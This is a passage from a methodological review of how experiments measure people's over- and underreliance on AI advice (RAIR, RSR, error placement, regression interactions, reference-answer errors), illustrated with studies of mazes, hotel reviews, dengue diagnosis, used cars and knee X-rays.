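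People's first answers or a control group can show whether people found one AI's cases harder than the other's, as in the game-show experiment. Matching the two AIs on accuracy isn't enough, because they may still make mistakes on different cases, and some mistakes are easier for people to catch.

AIs may also differ in how well their confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions than a more accurate one if its scores make this distinction better. For example, an AI that is wrong in 30 cases but reports low confidence in most of them could be more useful than one that is wrong in 20 and reports the same confidence every time.

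## How do task difficulty and the choice of cases the AI gets wrong affect the rates?

Two AIs can both be right in 70 cases out of 100 but make their 30 mistakes on different cases. One might misjudge hotel reviews that almost anyone could classify, while the other fails only on reviews that people also tend to get wrong. *Error placement* means whether the AI's mistakes fall on cases that are easy or hard for people. It can change a person's scores even if they handle every disagreement the same way.

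### The same person with different errors

Earlier we took the overreliance rate apart for tasks with two options, assuming that people never drop an answer that the AI confirms. If *w* is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the first answer is already wrong, then:

overreliance rate = *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − RSR)

The underreliance rate has a matching formula. If *v* is the share of correct-advice cases in which the first answer is wrong, then:

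underreliance rate = *v*(1 − RAIR)

Now suppose we move the AI's errors to different cases. The first person still gets 60 of the 100 reviews right alone, the AI still gets 70 right, and RAIR and RSR both stay at 0.60.

| | AI errs mostly on easy cases | Running example | AI errs mostly on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice wrong (*w*) | 3 of 30 (0.1) | 15 of 30 (0.5) | 27 of 30 (0.9) |
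| First answer wrong, advice correct (*v*) | 37 of 70 (0.53) | 25 of 70 (0.36) | 13 of 70 (0.19) |
| Overreliance rate | 46% | 70% | 94% |
| Underreliance rate | 21% | 14% | 7% |
| Agreement rate | 69% | 81% | 93% |
| Final accuracy | 71% | 69% | 67% |

From left to right, the overreliance rate doubles and the underreliance rate falls by two-thirds, although the person is just as good at resisting wrong advice and no better at accepting correct advice. A researcher who saw only the final answers would probably conclude that this person follows the AI on the right much more readily.

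Final accuracy changes less, but it is above the AI's 70% in the left column and below it in the other two. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when final accuracy beats both the person alone and the AI alone, so the person relies appropriately only in the left column, where the AI errs on easy cases. The person and the AI are both wrong on only 3 cases there, so someone who settled every disagreement correctly would get 97 answers right. When the AI errs on hard cases, both are wrong on 27, and settling every disagreement correctly would give 73 right answers.

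Real questions vary enough in difficulty for this to matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 two-option questions written so that people would often get them wrong. The share of people who answered correctly ranged from 19% to 88% across the questions. People with an RSR of 0.60 would have an overreliance rate of 89% if the AI were wrong on the 19% question, and 47% if it were wrong on the 88% question.

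### Why RAIR and RSR are not immune

RAIR and RSR stayed the same in the table only because we assumed they would. Real people switch more often when they are unsure, as Tejeda and colleagues found with noisy photographs, so their RAIR and RSR depend on which cases they and the AI disagree about.

Suppose someone judges 100 easy reviews and 100 hard ones. Alone, the person gets 80% of the easy reviews right and can only guess on the hard ones. The AI is right on half of each set. When the person disagrees with the AI, they switch to its answer 20% of the time on easy reviews and 60% on hard ones, whether or not the AI is right.

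| | Easy reviews | Hard reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right | 2 of 10 (20%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| Switches when the AI is wrong | 8 of 40 (20%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 23 of 65 (35%) |

Their RAIR is 0.49 and their RSR is 0.65. RAIR + RSR − 1 is 0.13, which suggests that they can tell good advice from bad, even though they can't within either the easy reviews or the hard ones. RAIR covers only the reviews they first got wrong, which are mostly hard, while RSR covers only those they first got right, which are mostly easy.

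The 0.13 partly reflects a real ability. This person knows when they are unsure, and they avoid some mistakes by switching more often at those times. But this is knowledge about their own answers, and it would help them just as much if they never looked closely at the advice.

Which reviews the AI gets wrong can make the effect much larger. If the AI were right on all the hard reviews and wrong on all the easy ones, this person's RAIR would be 0.60 and their RSR 0.80, so RAIR + RSR − 1 would be 0.40, and they would seem good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If the AI were right on the easy reviews and wrong on the hard ones, the same habits would give a RAIR of 0.20, an RSR of 0.40 and a result of −0.40, as if the person preferred incorrect advice.

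Another problem with RSR is that a correct first answer may be a lucky guess. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw advice without explanations got 55.5% of their first answers right. If they either knew the answer or tossed a coin, they would have known about 11 answers in every 100 and guessed the other 89, getting 44.5 of those right. About four in five correct first answers would then have been luck.

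Knowledge comes in degrees, so this fraction is only a rough illustration. But someone who gives up a lucky guess for wrong advice lowers their RSR, even though they had no good reason to prefer their own answer. A low RSR on a hard task may just mean that people had little knowledge to rely on. Researchers can use confidence ratings to check whether people mostly gave up answers they were unsure of.

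### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied difficulty directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They proposed that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation is as much work as doing the task, many people won't do it.

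Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could spot the mistake.

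The researchers chose four exits because someone who guesses will agree with a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if there are two exits.

In the first study, 170 people did a mixture of easy and medium mazes and another 170 did hard ones. Later studies tested written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted path, and different bonuses for correct answers. The table gives the estimated differences in overreliance. Positive numbers mean more overreliance in the condition named first.

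| Comparison | Mazes | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes against easy ones, no explanation | Easy and medium | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions against highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
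| Written directions against highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent per maze against 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The estimates appear to be differences in log odds. If so, the estimate of 1.74 means that on hard mazes the odds of following a wrong suggestion were almost six times as high without a highlighted path as with one.

These results fit the idea that people check the AI more when checking is easy or the reward is higher. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the AI's mistakes obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

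Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that explanations help more when the task is harder, but the evidence for this is less clear. The intervals for easy and medium mazes are wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes, and different people did the hard mazes.

It is also unclear why people over-relied more on medium mazes than on easy ones. The researchers had tested the mazes on six people, keeping an easy maze only if all six solved it and a medium or hard maze only if at least one failed. People would therefore have made more mistakes on the medium mazes even without advice, and the study can't separate these mistakes from the AI's influence because it didn't record people's answers before they saw the advice. But each maze had four exits, so only some of these mistakes would match the AI's. Someone who got 30% of medium mazes wrong alone, and chose evenly among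 the three wrong exits, would coincidentally pick the AI's exit in only 10% of the medium mazes where the AI was wrong.

The comparisons between explanations are more reliable because both groups in each comparison did mazes of the same difficulty. The comparison involving written directions is weaker than the others because the researchers recruited the written-directions group later and compared it with people who had seen the highlighted path in the first study.

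Before the maze studies, the same researchers had tried to vary difficulty with questions about Wikipedia articles, giving people one paragraph to read in the easy version and five in the hard version. They stopped early because the effects seemed small, and they suspect that the hard version wasn't hard. At least 7 of the 17 people who were given five paragraphs and no explanation said they had skimmed or searched for the answer. Designing a task to be difficult doesn't guarantee that it will be. The failed attempt also leaves some doubt about how well the maze results apply to more ordinary tasks.

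### An AI that diagnosed too much dengue

The AI's errors can also follow a pattern that has little to do with difficulty. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten and colleagues studied *class imbalance*, where some possible answers are much rarer than others in an AI's training data.

In one study, two AIs learned to diagnose colds, influenza and dengue from invented patient records. The first learned from equal numbers of records for each disease. The second learned from records of which about 90% were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. On the same test records, the first AI was right 82% of the time and the second 73%.

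Each of 46 people then diagnosed 60 patients with one AI and 60 with the other, giving a first answer before seeing the advice. For each AI, the researchers picked 30 correct predictions and 30 incorrect ones, so each AI was right in half of its cases.

| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

The differences in RAIR (p < 0.001) and RSR (p = 0.011) were significant. With the unbalanced AI, people gave up about 25% of their correct answers after wrong advice but only 12% of their wrong answers after correct advice. Because there were three possible diagnoses, people may have changed some of that 25% to the third diagnosis rather than the AI's. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that class imbalance disrupts people's ability to rely appropriately on an AI, and suggest that some participants noticed the AI's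 bias and stopped listening to its advice.

Another possible explanation for the low RAIR is that participants used the information they had been given, which was misleading about these patients. Before they started, they read that dengue was "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. But dengue was as common as a cold among the balanced AI's patients, and the unbalanced AI's patients included even more of it. Someone who believed the briefing would reject most diagnoses of dengue. Rejecting them when the patient had a cold would give a high RSR, and rejecting them when the patient had dengue would give a low RAIR, which is the pattern in the table.

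Both AIs were right half the time, so von Felten and colleagues argue that the differences in reliance must come from how the errors were distributed, not overall quality. But the two AIs also advised on different patients, and one set may have been harder to diagnose.

People's first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice on that patient, also changed during the experiment. As people worked through the patients, the odds of answering dengue instead of a cold fell with the balanced AI (an odds ratio of 0.90) and rose with the unbalanced AI (about 1.11). The statistical model appears to treat each person's 240 answers as independent, so the reported p-value of 0.003 overstates the evidence for this.

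If the shift is real, people who pick up an AI's habit of diagnosing dengue will start to make its mistakes on their own. That raises *w*, and with it the overreliance rate. RSR doesn't capture this influence, because it leaves out cases where the person's first answer already matches the wrong advice.

### How researchers choose the errors

A good AI makes too few mistakes for a short experiment, so Schemmer and colleagues oversampled the errors of their 86% accurate AI until it was right in only half of the selected cases. They chose reviews so that positive and negative ones appeared equally often among the AI's correct and incorrect predictions, but the reviews it got right and wrong may still differ in difficulty.

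Including extra cases that the AI gets wrong also changes when people should follow its advice. Suppose someone is right on 55% of reviews and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 86% of the time, it will be right in about 83% of their disagreements, so the person should switch to its answer unless they have a strong reason not to. If researchers choose cases that lower the AI's accuracy to 50%, it will be right in only 45% of disagreements, and the person should usually keep their own answer. Participants who expect the AI to have its usual accuracy and switch accordingly will therefore look too trusting in the experiment.

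Researchers could instead train a worse AI, which would make enough mistakes without any selection. Chen, Liao and colleagues decided against this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) because a worse AI's errors and explanations would not be realistic for a system that anyone would want to use. They selected 10 correct and 6 incorrect predictions from a better AI.

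Simulating the AI gives researchers the most control, because they can choose which cases it gets wrong and make every explanation as clear as they like. Raees and Papangelis found simulated AIs in 7 of their 22 papers and warn that people may not respond to them as they would to real ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues split their AI's errors equally among mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants wouldn't notice a pattern. This avoids one distortion, but real AIs often have patterns in their errors, and noticing them is one of the main ways people learn when to distrust an AI.

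Other researchers vary the type of error within the experiment. In one experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 participants saw an AI with no errors, an AI that missed people in ways the researchers considered plausible, and an AI that also raised false alarms. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans (2022) varied the accuracy and bias of advice in a game about drilling for oil. The game was deliberately unfamiliar, so no participant had relevant expertise. People scored better with the advice, and how much they improved was related to the game's difficulty and the advice's accuracy.

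The order of the errors also matters. According to von Felten and colleagues, Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that people who formed a good first impression of an AI were more likely to over-rely on it. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression among the factors that made reliance less appropriate. If everyone sees the cases in the same order and the AI fails on the first three, the scores may reflect that order more than they reflect the AI or the people.

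For people who did the easy and medium mazes, the AI's six errors appeared at random positions among the 30 test mazes. Randomising the positions stops any one order from biasing the average. But one participant may still meet three errors in the first five mazes while another meets none, which makes individuals harder to compare. Dividing the cases into blocks with equal numbers of errors would reduce this problem.

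### Separating difficulty from reliance

The simplest remedy is to measure each case's difficulty by having people answer it without advice. Researchers can use a control group or a pilot study for this, while a two-stage design collects the unaided answers automatically. Chen, Liao and colleagues compromised by having people answer all 16 cases alone and then again, in random order, with the AI. This gave them each person's unaided answer to every case without asking for it immediately before the advice.

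A pilot with six people, as in the maze studies, is too small to tell an easy case from a moderately difficult one, since a maze that 85% of people can solve has a 38% chance of being solved by all six. With about 100 people, the standard error of each case's unaided accuracy would be 5 percentage points or less.

Once researchers know how difficult the cases are, they can choose cases with correct and wrong advice that people find equally hard, which makes *w* and *v* equal. If the first person were right on 60% of each, their overreliance rate would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 64% and their underreliance rate would be 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%. The spread of difficulty must match too, because a mixture of very easy and very hard cases can have the same average as a set of moderate ones. If the AI mostly fails on hard cases, matching also leaves out many of its typical errors.

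A stronger remedy is to show each case with correct advice to some people and wrong advice to others. For every hotel review, the AI would tell a random half of participants that it was fake and the other half that it was genuine. Correct and wrong advice would then cover the same reviews, so a difference in how people respond couldn't come from one set being harder.

RAIR and RSR can still mislead even when the AI is right equally often on easy and hard reviews. RAIR covers the people who got a review wrong and RSR covers those who got it right, so hard reviews count for more in RAIR. In the example with 200 reviews, the AI was right on half of each kind, yet the person seemed able to tell good advice from bad. Comparing switch rates among reviews of similar difficulty before averaging them solves this. That person's switch rate was 20% on easy reviews and 60% on hard ones whether the AI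 was right or wrong, so the comparison correctly shows no ability to tell good advice from bad.

When researchers assign advice this way, they have to invent errors, which may not resemble real ones. A real AI might classify a fake review as genuine because it contains convincing details about the room. If researchers simply reverse the AI's answers, a blatant advertisement may be labeled genuine, a mistake no decent AI would make. Participants will spot such mistakes easily and may then distrust the AI's other advice. If the experiment includes explanations, the researchers also have to invent reasons for the wrong answers.

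Researchers can avoid inventing errors by using two real AIs and choosing reviews on which they disagree. When there are only two possible answers, one AI must be right and the other wrong, so each review comes with both correct and wrong advice from a working system. But reviews on which two good AIs disagree are probably harder than most.

How much a study should control for task difficulty and the choice of cases depends on its purpose. Researchers who want to know whether people can recognise bad advice need to remove the effect of difficulty. A hospital that wants to know how often its staff will repeat its AI's mistakes needs to study the mistakes the AI actually makes, on whichever patients they occur.

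## How should the rates be analysed and compared?

RAIR and RSR use only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right, so each participant may provide very few usable cases. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, but even with that many, researchers can still learn little about any one participant.

### A handful of usable cases

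In the hotel-review experiment, each person judged 8 reviews with correct advice and 8 with wrong advice, and about 55% of first answers were right. If first answers were equally accurate for both sets, a typical participant had 8 × 0.55 = 4.4 usable cases for RSR and 8 × 0.45 = 3.6 for RAIR.

Someone with four usable cases can score only 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. If their true RSR is 0.60, the standard error of their score is about 24 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points would take 24 usable cases, which would require nearly 90 reviews.

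The shortage of usable cases would be worse if the researchers hadn't selected so many of the AI's mistakes. With 16 ordinary reviews and an AI that is 86% accurate, the average participant would have about 1.2 usable cases for RSR, and more than a quarter of participants would have none.

He and colleagues calculated their scores from sets of six logic questions, only two of which came with wrong advice, so each participant had at most two usable cases for RSR. Someone who answers half of such questions correctly would have a one in four chance of having none. The standard deviations of RSR in their main comparison, 0.43 to 0.47, are close to the largest possible for those averages, so nearly everyone must have scored either 0 or 1. Longer experiments reduce this problem. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, each participant made 50 predictions.

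Group averages are much more precise than individual scores. In the hotel-review experiment, each group's average RSR had a standard error of about 3 points. With about 100 people per group, this implies a standard deviation of about 30 points for individual scores. Having so few usable cases would by itself produce a spread of about 20 points, so much of the apparent difference between participants was probably due to chance.

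This noise makes it harder, but not impossible, to find out what kind of person relies on AI appropriately. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as we would expect if trust makes people switch more often whether or not the AI is right.

### Averaging people or pooling cases

Researchers can turn many people's answers into one RSR either by calculating a score for each person and averaging the scores, or by pooling everyone's usable cases and calculating a single score.

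Suppose two people work without explanations and two work with explanations. Each person gets wrong advice on 30 reviews. In each pair, one person is good at spotting fake reviews and starts out right on 20 of the 30, while the other starts out right on only 5.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person keeps a correct answer | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 16 of 20 (0.80) |
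| Less skilled person keeps a correct answer | 1 of 5 (0.20) | 2 of 5 (0.40) |
| RSR, averaged over people | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| RSR, pooled over cases | 19 of 25 (0.76) | 18 of 25 (0.72) |

Explanations appear to help if we average people's scores, but to hurt if we pool their cases. Pooling gives the skilled people four times as much weight because they supply four times as many usable cases. Averaging gives everyone equal weight, even someone whose score is based on a single case.

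Averaging each person's rate is better for learning about a typical person, and pooling everyone's answers is better for learning what share of correct answers people keep after seeing wrong advice. Researchers who pool still have to account for 20 answers from one person not being 20 independent pieces of evidence. They can do this by calculating the standard error from repeated resamples of whole people, not single answers.

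The choice also matters to readers who use published scores to calculate how much AI advice improves accuracy over the person alone, because that formula needs pooled scores. For the hotel-review participants who saw explanations, the published RAIR and RSR imply a gain of about 0.7 percentage points, if first answers were equally accurate whether the AI's advice was correct or wrong. The actual gain was 2.5 points. Averaging scores over people may explain part of the gap, as may participants changing answers that the AI had confirmed.

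Averaging is also a problem when some people have no usable cases. Leaving them out changes the mix of skill in the sample, because people without usable cases for RAIR tend to be the most skilled and those without any for RSR the least. Scoring them zero is worse, because it treats someone who never had the chance to follow good advice as if they had rejected it.

Berger and colleagues faced a similar choice when they estimated switching from control groups. They calculated a rate for each case and averaged the rates. If everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI, they set the rate to zero, although nobody could have switched to the AI's answer. This lowers the average, probably more for correct advice, since unanimous agreement is most likely on easy cases that the AI gets right. They also set the rate to zero when people seemed to move away from the advice, which raises the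 average. If advice has no effect, chance will produce rates such as +10% in some cases and −10% in others, and replacing the negative rates with zeros leaves a positive average.

### Did the aid help people tell right advice from wrong?

A regression can use every answer without first calculating a score for each person. Suppose researchers want to know whether an aid, such as an explanation, improves people's use of advice. A logistic regression models the log odds that a person's final answer matches the advice:

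log odds of following = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × correct + *b*₂ × aid + *b*₃ × correct × aid + person + case

Here "correct" is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and "aid" is 1 if the person has the aid and 0 if not. The terms "person" and "case" are varying intercepts, which account for some people following advice more than others and for people agreeing with the advice more on some cases than on others. A model that combines varying intercepts with effects shared by everyone is called a mixed-effects model.

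| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b*₁ | How much more people follow correct advice than wrong advice without the aid |
| *b*₂ | How much the aid changes the following of wrong advice |
| *b*₂ + *b*₃ | How much the aid changes the following of correct advice |
| *b*₃ | Whether the aid helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice |

The coefficient of interest is *b*₃, the interaction. If an aid only makes people more willing to follow the AI, *b*₂ will be positive and *b*₃ will be about zero.

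Estimating *b*₃ fairly is also easier than estimating *b*₁. If the wrong-advice cases are harder, the extra difficulty distorts *b*₁ but largely cancels out of *b*₃, because people with and without the aid see the same cases.

In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, each participant judged whether 16 cars were reasonably priced. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. Participants who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% versus 69.8%, p = 0.004) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%, p = 0.04). The interaction was −0.019 (p = 0.908), so there was no sign that the separate verdicts helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

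The experiment also varied whether people saw written explanations. Explanations significantly increased the following of correct advice (from 69.9% to 74.6%, p = 0.007) but had no significant effect on the rejection of wrong advice (40.0% to 37.7%, p = 0.515). These results don't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because one significant result and one nonsignificant result don't show that the two effects differ. The interaction tests this directly, and it was small and far from significant (about 0.14, p ≈ 0.4). Explanations did make people more accurate overall (p = 0.025, one-sided), but people can easily become more accurate by agreeing more often with an AI that is right three-quarters of the time.

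These results don't rule out an effect of the aids on judgement. The standard error for the separate verdicts was 0.165, so the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about −0.34 to 0.30. The separate verdicts could therefore have improved the odds of following correct advice, relative to wrong advice, by up to 36% or worsened them by up to 29%.

An experiment big enough to study accuracy can easily be too small to study discernment. The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point difference in accuracy. The interaction is harder to detect because only four of each person's 16 cars came with wrong advice. Given its standard error, an 80% chance of detecting it would require an effect about as large as people following correct advice 79% of the time instead of 70%, with no change for wrong advice.

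### Cases vary as well as people

The used-car experiment's main regression predicted whether the final answer was right, not whether it matched the advice. In that model, the 64 cars varied widely in difficulty (a standard deviation of 0.93 in log odds), while the participants hardly differed in accuracy. If people judged an average car correctly 65% of the time, they would be right 42% of the time on a car one standard deviation harder and 82% of the time on a car one standard deviation easier.

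Researchers who leave out varying intercepts for cases risk treating the peculiarities of a few cars as a general fact about AI advice. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this if everyone sees the same eight mistakes.

Participants may have treated the advice differently even though their accuracy did not vary. Someone who follows the AI more than others do gains accuracy when it is right and loses accuracy when it is wrong, so differences in willingness to follow it partly cancel out. These differences would be easier to see in a model of whether participants followed the advice.

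Varying intercepts may not be enough either. An explanation might expose the AI's mistake on one car but make its mistake on another more convincing. Researchers can allow for this by letting the aid's effect vary between cases. The used-car analysis varied only the intercepts, as planned in advance, so its standard errors may be somewhat too small.

If researchers have recorded first answers, they can run the same regression on disagreements alone, with switching as the outcome. *b*₁ then measures the gap between RAIR and 1 − RSR, and *b*₃ shows whether the aid widened that gap. People with few usable cases have less influence on the result, and researchers don't have to give anyone an arbitrary score of zero. However, the sample is smaller because it excludes the confirmation cases.

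### Odds and percentage points can disagree

Suppose an aid doubles the first person's odds of following the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. Without the aid, they follow correct advice in 60 of 70 cases, or odds of 6 to 1. Doubling those odds to 12 to 1 raises the rate from 86% to 92%. They follow wrong advice in 21 of 30 cases, or odds of 7 to 3, and doubling those odds to 14 to 3 raises the rate from 70% to 82%.

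The regression interaction is exactly zero, but the gap between the two rates shrinks from 16 to 10 percentage points. Someone comparing the gaps in percentage points would conclude that the aid had damaged the person's judgement.

Log odds fit the idea that people have a threshold for following advice and the aid only lowers it. Percentage points translate directly into numbers of right and wrong decisions. On either scale, the difference is zero for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often, so the choice of scale doesn't affect whether there is any discernment, but it can affect whether discernment appears to have grown. Papers should therefore report the four underlying percentages as well as the interaction.

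### When the reference answer is wrong

No regression can correct for a mistaken reference answer. In a task with two options, the mistake reverses the scoring of both the advice and the person's first answer, so a disagreement that belongs in RAIR is counted in RSR, or vice versa.

Suppose the reference answer is wrong in 3 of the first person's 15 disagreements where the AI seems to be wrong, and the person switched in all three. Those switches were good decisions, so the person's true RSR is 9 of 12, or 0.75 instead of 0.60, and their true RAIR is 18 of 28, or 0.64. RAIR + RSR − 1 rises from 0.20 to 0.39. Three errors in 100 reference answers had therefore reduced the person's measured ability to tell good advice from bad to just over half its true value. The switch rate is still 21 of 40, because it doesn't depend on the reference answer.

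Errors in the reference answers distort the measured rate of overreliance more when the AI is more accurate. If 5% of reference answers are wrong at random and the AI is right 70% of the time, about 11% of its apparent mistakes are actually correct. If it is right 90% of the time, that share rises to 32%. Part of what looks like overreliance on a very accurate AI may therefore be people accepting correct advice.

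The measured rate of overreliance can depend on which reference answer is used. Baltay and colleagues scored their students' decisions about knee X-rays against both the original labels and the grades of their panel (one board-certified radiologist and two in training). Overreliance was 15.6% with the original labels and 7.8% with the panel's grades.

These figures are shares of all decisions, not of decisions with wrong advice, and the second leaves out the 23 X-rays that the panel considered too doubtful to classify. The table converts both figures into overreliance rates using the paper's counts. It also includes two alternatives that keep all 50 X-rays.

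| Reference answer | X-rays the AI gets wrong | Overreliance, share of all decisions | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, all X-rays | 15 of 50 | 15.6% | 52% |
| Original labels, doubtful X-rays dropped | 7 of 27 | 11.4% | 44% |
| Panel's grades, doubtful X-rays dropped | 6 of 27 | 7.8% | 35% |
| Panel's grades, doubtful X-rays counted as healthy | 15 of 50 | 13.9% | 46% |
| Panel's grades, doubtful X-rays counted as arthritis | 20 of 50 | 20.9% | 52% |

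Overreliance fell by 7.8 points as a share of all decisions, with 4.2 points coming from dropping the doubtful X-rays and 3.6 from relabelling some of the others. The panel relabelled only five X-rays, all from healthy to arthritis. The AI had said "arthritis" for three of them, so 101 decisions to agree with it changed from overreliance to correct reliance. It had said "healthy" for the other two, so 51 decisions to agree with it changed from correct reliance to overreliance.

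This does not prove that the true figure is half the original one. If the doubtful X-rays are counted as arthritis, overreliance makes up a larger share of all decisions than under the original labels, but its rate is about the same. The kind of error also depends on how these X-rays are treated. When they were dropped, every case of overreliance involved failing to detect arthritis that the AI had also missed. When they were counted as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases involved accepting a false alarm.

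The panel's grades aren't clearly closer to the truth either. Before the panel members discussed the X-rays, their chance-corrected agreement on the five-point arthritis scale was only 0.18. Their grades were also higher on average than the original labels, so they may just have had a lower threshold for seeing arthritis.

Although the AI had learned from the same dataset's labels, Baltay and colleagues found no sign in these 50 X-rays that it tended to repeat the labels' errors. The AI agreed with the original label on 61% of the X-rays where the panel disagreed with that label, compared with 82% of the rest. But the researchers had selected the X-rays to give the AI a fixed mix of errors, so this can't show how it behaves in general.

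Conclusions about individuals were even less stable. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate under the original labels but more accurate under the panel's grades, though the second association was not significant.

Baltay and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they constructed the reference answer, how they handled ambiguous cases, and how well the experts agreed. They also recommend separating missed disease from false alarms. Publishing the results under each reasonable treatment of the ambiguous cases would also help, because readers could then see which conclusions depend on that choice.

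### Which measure for which question?

Every measure in the table below except the overall switch rate depends on the reference answer, so each of those measures should be reported with the details that Baltay and colleagues ask for.

| Question | Measure | Design | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good are decisions made with the AI? | Accuracy of final answers | One-stage or two-stage, matching how people will use the AI | Accuracy of the AI alone and of people alone on the same cases |
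| How often do people end up repeating the AI's mistakes or rejecting its correct answers? | Overreliance and underreliance rates | Either design, with the AI's real errors | Both rates, the AI's accuracy, and how often people make the same mistakes unaided |
| How often does advice change people's minds? | Switch rate | Two-stage, or an estimate from a control group | Number of disagreements, and the share in which the AI was right |
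| Do people accept corrections and resist wrong advice? | RAIR and RSR | Two-stage | Both scores, usable cases per person, whether scores are averaged or pooled, and the number of confirmation cases |
| Can people tell good advice from bad? | RAIR + RSR − 1, compared within levels of difficulty | Two-stage, ideally with correct and wrong advice on the same cases | Difficulty of the cases and people's confidence in their first answers |
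| Did an aid help them tell good advice from bad? | Interaction between the aid and whether the AI is right | Random assignment to the aid, with the same cases for both groups | The four underlying percentages, the interval for the interaction, and the numbers of people and cases |
| Does advice make people surer of mistakes they share with the AI? | Change in confidence in confirmation cases | Two-stage, with confidence ratings before and after the advice | Separate figures for shared mistakes and shared correct answers |
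| What would happen if the AI were withdrawn? | Difference in errors between people with and without advice | Randomised control group under normal working conditions | Errors prevented and errors brought back, as separate figures |
| Do people with the AI do better than either would alone? | Final accuracy minus the higher of the two separate accuracies | Two-stage, or one-stage with a control group | The AI's usual accuracy, if the researchers selected its errors |

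## What have studies of explanations and language model advice found with these measures?

Researchers have tried many ways to help people use AI advice well, with mixed results. Of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that interventions had a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five found a negative influence, and six found no explicit effect. A paper can count in more than one of these groups.

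The tally is less informative than it looks. Where Raees and Papangelis name the interventions, they cite only five papers as positive. Most of the "negative" group are conditions that nobody designed to help, such as difficult tasks or a poor first impression of the AI. The maze experiments count as both positive, because they made checking easier, and negative, because harder mazes led to more overreliance.

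The "no effect" group includes explanations that highlight features of a case or show similar examples. But an explanation may end up in this group even if it changes people's behaviour a lot, if it makes them follow more of both the correct and the wrong advice. It is more useful to measure how often people follow each kind of advice separately.

### Explanations usually make people agree more

Several experiments described earlier allow this comparison:

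| Experiment | Aid | Use of correct advice | Rejection of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues (beer reviews, LSAT questions) | Explanation of the AI's answer | Up | Down |
| Chen and colleagues (tutors' praise) | Written explanation | Up | Down |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (used cars) | Separate verdicts on photographs and specifications | Up | Down |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (used cars) | Written explanation | Up | No clear change |
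| Schemmer and colleagues (hotel reviews) | Highlighted words | Up (borderline) | No clear change |
| *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (LSAT questions) | Highlighting of words the AI was unsure about | No clear change | Up |
| Buçinca and colleagues (meals) | Answering first, waiting or clicking for advice | Probably down | Up |

In each of the first five rows, people followed more of the correct advice but did not clearly reject more of the wrong advice. This is the best-supported finding about explanations, because different research groups found it with different tasks and kinds of AI.

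Whether more agreement is good depends on the AI's accuracy. For example, the written explanations made people more accurate about used cars, but that AI was right three-quarters of the time.

The clearest exception is the hard mazes, where the highlighted path let people check the AI's answer. A list of the words that made an AI call a review fake doesn't let people check its answer in the same way. But the evidence for this comes mainly from one research group and one kind of puzzle.

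The last two rows have the opposite pattern, in which people become warier of the AI in general. Only the plain disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* seemed to help with both correct and incorrect advice, and that result comes from two LSAT questions.

### Quiz experts with two AI partners

Twenty of the 22 papers in the review studied novices, mostly crowd workers, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced players of quizbowl, an academic trivia competition, who competed in nine teams over 24 games.

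In one part of each game, a team discussed a question and gave a first answer. The players then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The 16 agents used language models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

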